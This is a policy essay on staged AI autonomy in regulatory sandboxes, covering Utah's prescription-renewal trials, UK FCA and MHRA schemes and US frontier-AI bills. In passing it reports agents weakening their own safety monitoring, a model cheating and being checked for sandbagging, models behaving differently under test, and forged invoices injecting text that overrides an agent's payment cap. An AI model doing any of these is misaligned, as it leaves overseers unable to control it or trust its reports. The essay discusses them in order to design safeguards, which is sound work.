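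- **Require it.** The AI could renew a prescription only if it had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had agreed to a free video visit.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and ask patients who declined for their reasons.
- **Change nothing.**

The office chose encouragement over a strict rule. It pointed out that American telehealth services, urgent care clinics and pharmacists already renew or issue prescriptions without full records. Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency refill based on pharmacy records alone. A strict rule would also exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help, since one survey found that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The memorandum also cites an estimate that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

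These points are serious, but the office admits the comparison is imperfect. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. The office also concedes that missing information generally matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the trial covers.

Another weakness in its argument is that one of its reasons for not requiring records, that a physician reviews every renewal, applies only in phase one. It would make more sense to encourage access to records now and require it, at least for the riskier drugs, once the AI can renew them without prior approval. The data on why patients decline would help the state judge how many people such a rule would exclude.

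### Who pays for a mistake

Under the contract, a patient harmed by the AI can still seek any available remedy from Doctronic. So can anyone else except the licensing division, which has agreed not to act against the company over the renewals the contract permits. Doctronic must also cover claims against the state that arise from the trial.

A patient with the right to sue may still not have a clear case. Normally the physician who signs a prescription is responsible for problems with it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI will have the same responsibility, because courts have not yet had to decide. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, which could pay a successful claim but doesn't settle whether a claim should succeed.

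The company's terms of service had made matters worse for patients by declaring that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. It reasoned that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement and should accept the resulting liability. The state's slides list updated terms among the changes to the trial.

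The office was right to intervene. If a firm can get trial permission for an act and disclaim responsibility for it, its customers bear the risk. But the state should have read the terms before the launch. It could have required the firm, as a condition of the contract, to accept a physician's ordinary liability, which would have left the courts much less to decide.

### A numerical rule for psychiatric drugs

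Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion Health, fills the largest gap in the Doctronic contract. Legion's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients who already have a treatment plan. It may not handle controlled substances or antipsychotics, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, or serve anyone who has been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Patients with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy go straight to a human clinician. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* dates the signing to mid-March.

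The phases resemble Doctronic's, but PYMNTS reports a pass mark for each of the first two. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals (at most four disagreements) before the AI can act without prior review. They must then agree with more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine disagreements) before the state moves to random monthly checks.

This rule separates good systems from slightly worse ones fairly well. If physicians agreed with an AI 99% of the time, it would pass the first phase about nine times in ten, compared with about one time in eight if they agreed 97% of the time. Neither of Doctronic's published rates, 91% and 97%, would meet the 98% mark, although the two trials may not count disagreements in the same way.

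The AI can pass with four disagreements whether they concern paperwork or suicidal patients. A reviewer may also agree with the AI because both missed the same thing, which is the problem the American College of Physicians identified. A better rule would also stop the promotion after a single dangerous renewal until someone has found the cause. Still, because the threshold is published, the state has to explain itself if it promotes a system that fell short, and the company can't easily argue afterwards that 96% was good enough.

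The state had about 40 more proposals for healthcare trials awaiting evaluation when it prepared its slides. It could apply such a rule to all of them, setting the number for each by how much harm an error could cause.

### Automated advice at the FCA

The FCA has tested AI that may act with less review, but it has published much less about the terms. Human advisers checked most of the robo-advice in its early tests, whereas Count Finance ran a live test of fully automated savings and investment recommendations. The company also examined its internal controls and reporting, according to the FCA.

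The FCA does not say in its account whether an adviser could stop a recommendation before a customer acted on it. The app may therefore have acted autonomously during the test, or it may only have made recommendations that an adviser could block. There is also no published limit on the number of customers. Another sandbox firm, Bourn AI, tested generative AI for assessing small businesses for credit, and it is unclear whether the AI could decide on a loan or only advise a lender. These omissions matter more as AI becomes common in the sandbox. In 2025, 31% of applications to the sandbox and the FCA's advice service involved AI.

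AI Live Testing is a separate FCA service for firms that are ready to use an AI system in the market. The FCA announced the first cohort, which included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, in December 2025 and planned to start a second in April 2026. The firms' projects concern retail customers, for example helping people make decisions about spending and saving. The FCA offers the firms advice from its own staff and from Advai, a company specializing in AI testing.

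Licensed banks can usually use a new AI model without a trial permission, so a trial gives them a chance to discuss the model with their regulator before a problem arises. The FCA gains evidence about how firms test and monitor AI, but the bank still decides, within the ordinary rules, how many actions its AI may take alone.

The FCA has promised to be clearer in 2026 about what it wants to see in sandbox tests. For a product like Count Finance's, the FCA could start by publishing which actions the software takes without approval and the error rate at which the firm would restore the human check.

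### The AI Airlock: testing the evidence

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for AI medical devices called the AI Airlock. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). The products in that phase included software for taking clinical notes, diagnosing cancer and detecting eye disease. GMJ News describes the phase as a real-world evaluation that explored how to govern such products before formal approval.

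The Airlock tests evidence and does not grant permission. For example, a company and the regulator might work out how to detect that a cancer tool has become less accurate since its approval. They would learn what a future application should contain, but the tool would gain no new power to act without a clinician. A successful project does not lead to a staged transfer of decisions to the software.

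On 23 November 2026 the MHRA opened a new Airlock for AI in mental health with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the National Health Service. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) invites developers to help determine what evidence should support such products and how regulators should judge it. NICE will use the project to test evaluation methods without affecting its live decisions. Clinicians and people with experience of mental illness will also take part.

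The press release cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. It adds that only some of these chatbots have a medical purpose and so may fall under medical device rules. Many people therefore already use chatbots that no regulator has admitted to a trial. The Airlock cannot limit that use, but it may help regulators decide what a company should have to prove before claiming that a chatbot treats depression.

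This kind of work should ideally come before a trial like Utah's. The American College of Physicians and the state disagree mostly about what counts as evidence that an AI can renew prescriptions safely, and they are arguing about it while the trial is running. An Airlock project could have settled some of these questions beforehand, such as whether reviewers should see the AI's recommendation. The project would have delayed the trial, but the trial spent at least its first seven months in phase one anyway.

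### How the trials compare

Of these schemes, only Legion Health's agreement is known to set a numerical promotion rule. Doctronic's contract fixes the number of patients in each phase but lets officials decide the standard of safety. The FCA has published no pass mark for Count Finance or AI Live Testing, so any decision to reduce human review in them depends on judgement or private terms. The two Airlock projects need no promotion rule because they do not give AI systems wider powers.

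| Trial | What the AI does alone | Main limits | Who reviews | Rule for the next stage | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, Utah | Phase one: questions patients and recommends. Later: renews prescriptions | About 190 drugs; 30–90 days; no new drugs or doses | Doctronic's physicians; independent review started | "Consistent safety", in officials' judgement | First physician agreed with 91% of recommended renewals; first or second with 97% |
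| Legion Health, Utah | Same, for psychiatric drugs | Stable patients; no controlled drugs or antipsychotics | Physicians | Over 98% agreement in 250 renewals, then over 99% in 1,000 | None found |
| Count Finance, FCA sandbox | Produces savings and investment advice; power to act on it unclear | Not published | Not published | Not published | No error rate |
| AI Live Testing, FCA | Varies by firm | Ordinary financial rules; each firm's own controls | The firm, with advice from the FCA and Advai | None published; the firm decides | None found |
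| AI Airlock, second phase | No new power | Ordinary medical device rules | MHRA and partners | Not applicable | No performance figures found |
| Mental health Airlock | No new power | Ordinary medical device rules, where they apply | MHRA, NICE and outside experts | Not applicable | None yet; opened November 2026 |

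## Could sandbox stages govern the granting of autonomy to AI systems?

Utah's prescription trials grant autonomy in stages for one kind of decision, and a regulator could try the same approach with others. The assistant that pays household bills is again a convenient example because its actions are simple and most of its mistakes cost a known sum.

Suppose a start-up has built an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by using other software) that reads and pays customers' bills. UK law generally requires a licence to make payments from other people's bank accounts. The FCA's original tools did not suit payment firms, so this example assumes a regulator that can write limits into such a licence. The figures are illustrative.

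| Stage | Customers | Money | Promotion rule | Demotion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts payments, which the customer sends | 2,000 | £500 per payment | At most 20 wrong in 2,000 drafts | No new customers while over 3% of a week's drafts are wrong |
| 2. Pays after the customer approves | 2,000 | £500 per payment; £2,000 per customer a month | At most 3 wrong in 9,000 proposals of up to £50 | Back to stage 1 after any payment without approval |
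| 3. Pays known suppliers alone | 500 | £50 per payment; £200 per customer a month | At most 3 wrong in 9,000 payments, over at least three months | Back to stage 2 after more than 3 wrong payments in a month, or one outside the limits |
| 4. Pays known suppliers alone, with a higher cap | 500 | £500 per payment; £2,000 per customer a month | At most 3 wrong in 9,000 payments before the customer limit rises | Back to stage 3 after more than 3 wrong payments in a month; back to stage 2 after one outside the limits |

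A payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong payee, is for the wrong amount, or arrives twice or late. At stage 2, independent reviewers and customers both look for errors, because customers may approve a payment without reading it.

The limits get tighter when the agent starts to pay without approval. Only 500 customers move to stage 3, and the rest keep approving their payments. The agent can spend up to £100,000 a month without approval at stage 3 and up to £1 million a month at stage 4. The number of customers is the same in both stages, so if errors increase at stage 4, the larger payments are the likely reason.

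### Proposals for staged autonomy

Several recent papers divide autonomy into levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The bill-payer's customer is an approver at stage 2 and an observer at stage 3. The paper also proposes "autonomy certificates" and treats autonomy as something a developer can choose separately from the system's capabilities.

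*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its five levels depend on how much accountability an organization is willing to assume. At the third, an agent's actions must be approved by a human, reversible, or otherwise limited in the damage they can do. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay at or below that level.

A system of levels also needs rules for when an agent should move between them. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) bases progress through its four stages on demonstrated reliability and safety. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) grants autonomy separately for each skill and requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization for promotion. Demotion happens automatically when quality falls. The bill-payer's rules follow the same pattern because a delay in promotion usually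 does less harm than a delay in demotion.

These are mostly designs for organizations that run agents. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead proposes that regulators require pre-deployment tests tied to standard levels of agency. It compares these tests to crash tests for cars. They would check whether an agent stays controllable and within its limits when someone tries to make it fail.

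A sandbox would add real customers and a regulator who decides on promotion. For that to protect people, six premises have to hold:

1. The law forbids the activity without permission.
2. The limits really do bound the exposure.
3. Conduct in the trial predicts conduct at scale.
4. Someone can measure whether the agent meets the promotion criteria.
5. The regulator can withdraw permission after people have come to depend on the agent.
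6. The regulator has enough skill, independence and speed.

### Does the agent need permission?

The start-up accepts the regulator's limits because it cannot lawfully move customers' money without a licence. But many grants of autonomy need no permission from any regulator. A company can let a coding agent change the company's software without review, and a person can let an assistant answer their email. Even for most high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act does not require a licence. For such uses, a trial permission would not allow anything that isn't already allowed.

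According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this question about permission is too narrow for the AI Act, whose sandboxes also collect evidence for revising the rules. Collecting evidence is a good reason to run a sandbox, but it gives the authority no power over a company that stays out.

The United States may introduce a licence for the most capable models, though neither of the two bills discussed here is law. On 3 December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act (press release carried by Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would test the models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). An earlier bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers above a computing-power threshold to submit their models for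 government testing before sale (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would decide whether a model may be released, whereas the bill-payer's stages govern what an agent built on a model may do. The same approved model might summarize meetings at one company and control customers' bank accounts at another. To make its approval a trial permission, the regulator would have to attach limits, such as releasing the model to only 1,000 businesses and barring it from payment systems. Approval without conditions would remove every limit at once, as the FCA does when a successful firm leaves its sandbox.

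Approval at release also comes too late to govern how the developer uses the model internally. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI (2026)). The SAFE AI Act, another bill that Hashim and colleagues compare, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to do this.

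Opponents of licensing object that it would slow useful work. *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the state bill's requirements, including the ability to shut models down promptly, would seriously hinder development, and that other states might follow with rules of their own. The governor later vetoed the bill.

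The objection is convincing against requiring a licence for every AI agent, because no regulator could examine every email assistant. It is much weaker for activities that already need a licence, such as payments, prescriptions and passenger transport. The regulator must decide on these requests anyway, and stages let it approve part of a request that it might otherwise refuse.

Officials may also control releases without a clear legal power to do so. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call. Yet Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. In August, senators asked the administration which legal authorities it intended to use to restrict models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*,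 2026). If the legal authority is unclear, companies may cooperate to keep good relations, but a regulator would struggle to enforce a customer limit against a company that refused.

### Can anyone keep the agent within its limits?

A start-up that has promised to serve only 500 customers has a reason to keep its promise, because it could lose its licence. Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that AI agents, by contrast, do not face penalties as employees do, and that organizations can't assume agents will recognize an unusual situation and hold back. Limits on an agent therefore have to work even if the agent ignores them.

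OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show that this is a practical problem. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

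The cases show that giving an agent a task does not confine it to that task, although they involve agents with broad access to computers and so are a poor guide to how often a bill-paying agent would misbehave. If the £50 cap is only an instruction, the agent may misread it, or a fraudulent invoice may contain text that leads the agent to ignore it. A bank that enforces the cap itself will reject a £51 payment whatever the agent intended.

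*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends permissions this narrow. They would specify which operations an agent may carry out and which tools or data it may use. An agent that delegated part of its task to another would have to pass on only the access needed for that part. The bill-payer could have a credential that works only for payments to suppliers on the customer's list, and it would need the customer's approval to add a supplier.

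A payment cap still leaves gaps. The agent could split a £90 bill into two payments of £45, although the monthly cap would limit how often this worked. If it can send email, it could agree to a £900 contract without paying anything. The regulator would have to limit commitments as well as payments, most simply by not letting the agent send email.

A limit on each agent can also fail if the agent is copied. Ten copies that may each spend £200 a month can together spend £2,000. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes limiting all the copies combined as well as each one, and setting a policy on when an agent may copy itself. For a bill-paying agent, the bank can apply the cap to the customer's account, however many copies have access to it.

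After the hacking incident, members of the House of Representatives proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This power could shorten an incident, but only once somebody notices it, so someone outside the agent's control has to enforce the limits from the start. That is feasible when every action passes through one bank, but much harder when an agent can write and run its own programs on a computer with open internet access, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

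### Would it behave the same way at scale?

After 9,000 payments with at most three mistakes, the regulator knows a good deal about how the agent handles ordinary bills, but less about how it would handle fraud, larger sums or a million customers.

The agents in the trial are all copies of one model, so a forged invoice that fools one will probably fool most of them, whereas one that fooled a human clerk might not fool the next. The earlier calculation, in which a clean test on 1,000 customers left a failure rate of 0.3% plausible, assumed that failures were independent. A shared weakness may cause no failures for months and then affect nearly every customer in a day.

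Fraudsters also have more reason to look for that weakness as the service grows. At stage 3 they could steal at most £100,000 a month, and only by fooling the agent for every customer. With a million customers under the same cap, they could steal up to £200 million a month. A trial without fraud may mean that the agent is hard to fool, or that nobody has tried yet.

The regulator can pay experts to attack the agent during the trial, similar to the adversarial tests in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. It can also limit how much a successful attack would earn. For example, the bank could hold payments to any recently added payee once all the agents together had sent that payee £5,000 in a day. A shared fault would then cost thousands of pounds before a person looked into it. Neither measure proves that the agent is safe at scale, but the second would still limit losses if the experts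 missed a fault.

A model might also behave well because it has recognized that it is in a test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for a related problem, whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. An automated review of the model's written reasoning helped establish that this was unlikely, and found many instances of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in the results. METR warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The method depends on readable reasoning and truthful answers from the developer.

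A live trial gives an AI agent fewer clues that it is being tested than a laboratory test does, because the bills and customers are real. The most obvious remaining clue is the approval step. An agent told that a customer will check each payment might take more or less care than it would alone. To remove this clue, the regulator could have the bank tell the agent that a payment has gone through while holding it for an hour for a reviewer. Reviewers would then see how the agent acts when it appears to be acting alone, and could still stop a bad payment. A capable agent might detect the delay from the account balance, so the bank would have to conceal it there too.

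The larger cap at stage 4 allows new kinds of payment, such as rent, tax and deposits for building work. The agent has proposed payments like these at stage 2, so the regulator has some evidence about them. It would have no such evidence if the next stage let the agent choose new suppliers or borrow money. Each new power needs its own period of approval first, which is a good argument for granting autonomy skill by skill, as *The Digital Apprentice* proposes.

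### Can the regulator measure readiness?

The rule of at most three wrong payments in 9,000 separates good agents from bad ones fairly well. If errors are independent, an agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 payments passes about 99% of the time, one that makes one in 3,000 passes about 65% of the time, and one that makes one in 1,000 passes about 2% of the time. Five hundred customers, each making six small payments a month, would provide 9,000 payments in three months.

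The evidence is also practical to gather. Checking 9,000 proposals at stage 2 would take 150 hours at a minute each. At stage 3, the regulator can compare the bills with the bank's records, so it does not have to trust the start-up's count.

A firm could still meet the rule with an agent that pays only the easiest bills and refers the others to the customer. Errors would stay low, but the service would be nearly useless and its record would cover few difficult bills. The regulator should set a minimum share of bills that the agent must handle. It should also count some errors separately, since paying the water company twice is a nuisance but paying a fraudster may reveal a weakness in every copy of the agent. Utah's numerical rule for psychiatric prescriptions has the same gap.

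A promotion rule is much harder to write for a general-purpose model. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk (U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). That aim is reasonable, but two careful evaluators could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, because nobody can measure catastrophic risk by running 9,000 trials and counting the failures.

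General test scores do not solve this. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A small rise in a score might reflect a large gain in ability, or hardly any. A regulator that promoted agents for reaching 80% on such a test would not know what it was allowing. The bill-payer example avoids this problem because the regulator counts mistakes in the same task it is granting autonomy for.

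For powerful models, demotion rules may be easier to write than promotion rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that three of the bill's four triggers for a "critical safety incident" require no harm: unauthorized access to the files that contain a model, deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls, and loss of control of a model. A regulator could send an agent back a stage after any of these events without estimating the probability of a disaster. The rule would apply only to events that someone detects, so a model that successfully deceived its developer would not trigger it.

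### Can the regulator take autonomy back?

Ahern recalls the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980: if a regulator waits too long, society and the economy may come to depend on a technology, which makes it hard to regulate. A staged trial lets the regulator act early, but it can also create that dependence. After a year of using the bill-paying agent, a customer may no longer know which bills she has or when they are due. If the regulator switched the agent off overnight, she might miss her rent.

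Returning to stage 2 would do much less harm. The agent would still find the bills and prepare the payments, and she would have to approve about six small ones a month. A company might find this harder. Suppose it uses a similar agent to pay 10,000 invoices a day and has kept only two people in its accounts department. At a minute per invoice, it would need about 21 full-time staff to approve them all. The regulator would then have to choose between unsafe payments and late ones, and the company's suppliers would probably urge the regulator not to restrict the agent.

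The regulator can keep demotion a realistic option by making firms practise it. It could return every customer to stage 2 for one week each quarter, and count any company that could not cope as having failed the exit plan. These exercises would annoy customers and give up some of the savings from automation. They seem justified for agents that handle wages or medicines, but excessive for an agent that renews magazine subscriptions.

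Withdrawal of permission also has to apply to actions the agent has already started. Shajari describes a trading agent that queues an order while it is allowed to make the trade. Before the order goes through, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit. If the system checks permission only when the order enters the queue, it will carry out a trade that is no longer allowed. His design gives each state of the agent's authority a version number and checks that number again just before the trade. In his tests, a gateway rejected such outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. He tested the design only for trading, but the bill-payer's bank would need a similar check on payments scheduled for the following week.

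His design would also reduce an agent's authority when circumstances change, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. A severe market disruption might return the trading agent to human approval because nobody had tested it in such conditions. A wave of convincing forged invoices elsewhere in the country could justify moving the bill-payer back to stage 2 before it had paid any.

Some permissions are impossible to withdraw. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies. A sandbox could still cover a service that uses the model, because the service has an operator and a licence, but it could not cover everyone else who has downloaded the model.

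### Can the regulator keep up?

A six-month test is short for a financial regulator but long for an AI company, because AI capabilities are improving so quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that AI "time horizons" on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. At that rate of doubling, time horizons would roughly triple during a six-month test (6 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.7 doublings).

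The whole process takes longer than the test. On the slowest timetable under the FCA's current targets and deadlines, a firm that needs a licence would finish its test about 19 months after applying. At the same rate of progress, time horizons would have grown about fortyfold by then.

These figures describe the best models available at each date. The agent in the trial stays as capable as it was if the start-up does not change the model. But by the end of the test, the start-up may want to replace a model that its competitors have abandoned, and the regulator would then have good evidence about a product that nobody wants to sell. Shajari would not presume that permission survives a change of model.

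The growth rate of the horizon shows how soon a regulator must expect a substantially different model, but the regulator would need a new test to find out which risks had changed. A new model might make fewer errors but also be better at finding ways around its limits. Nor does a threefold longer horizon mean that the model is three times as good at paying bills, because the horizon is measured on other tasks and at a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for payments.

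A test can be much shorter if the agent acts often and mistakes are found quickly. With 5,000 customers at stage 3, the start-up would reach 9,000 payments in about nine days, but ten times as many people would be exposed to errors. The three-month minimum also allows time to find errors that go unnoticed until the end of the month. The regulator could save time more safely by preparing its forms and automated checks beforehand, and by running the old and new models on the same bills while only the old one makes payments.

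Regulators may be shorter on expertise than on time. Ahern suggests that a lack of technical expertise, staff or money may help explain why some EU countries never opened a fintech sandbox. Among the US bills, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organizations to examine frontier models, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government test them itself. Private organizations may find it easier to hire specialists, but may also hesitate to offend the few companies whose models they examine. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act would require an annual official report on whether the audit industry remained independent. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted government rather than AI companies to set the standards.

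Even a skilled outsider may be unable to publish much of the evidence it finds. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its November 2026 study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. A regulator with legal powers could demand the same access and keep its own record, but more access would not have removed that uncertainty.

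*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) describes putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions Schiff has heard. Monitors who work there every day could follow a new model without waiting for an application. But they might also come to see things as the company does, just as a sandbox regulator might become a cheerleader for its firms. Someone outside the company should therefore decide when a system moves to the next stage.

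New laws take time too. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. At METR's rate, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. The power to order an emergency halt would apply almost immediately, so the government could stop a model long before it had a full system for assessing models.

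### Which systems suit a staged trial

The premises hold best for narrow, frequent tasks whose effects someone can reverse or refund. They weaken as an agent gains more ways to act and its mistakes become harder to undo. The table gives a rough judgement for five kinds of system.

| System | What suits it to stages | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bill-payer with caps enforced by a bank | Licensed activity; countable errors; refunds possible | Fraud that begins only at scale |
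| AI that renews low-risk prescriptions | Licensed activity; short renewals; physicians can take over | Missed symptoms may not show up in the results |
| Trading agent | Licensed activity; limits on each trade | Many copies may trade the same way and move the market |
| Coding agent with access to a company's live systems | Many tasks to learn from; some changes reversible | Often no permission needed; many ways around the limits |
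| Agents that do AI research inside a laboratory | Developer controls the computers | No customers to count; success is hard to measure; capabilities may change during the test |

A regulator could begin with the first two kinds, because it already licenses the activity and could return the decision to a person. For trading agents, it would also need a limit on what all the copies can do together and simulations of a market crisis. A company could voluntarily apply similar stages to its coding agents, starting in an isolated copy of its systems. This would only be a pilot, but if done carefully, it would be better than giving the agents full access on the first day.

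A limit on customers or payments would do almost nothing to constrain AI research inside a laboratory. The limits in the SAFE AI Act are more relevant. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Act would let a federal agency require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Such limits would slow the changes in capability that make test results out of date, but the agency would first have to find a way to measure those changes.
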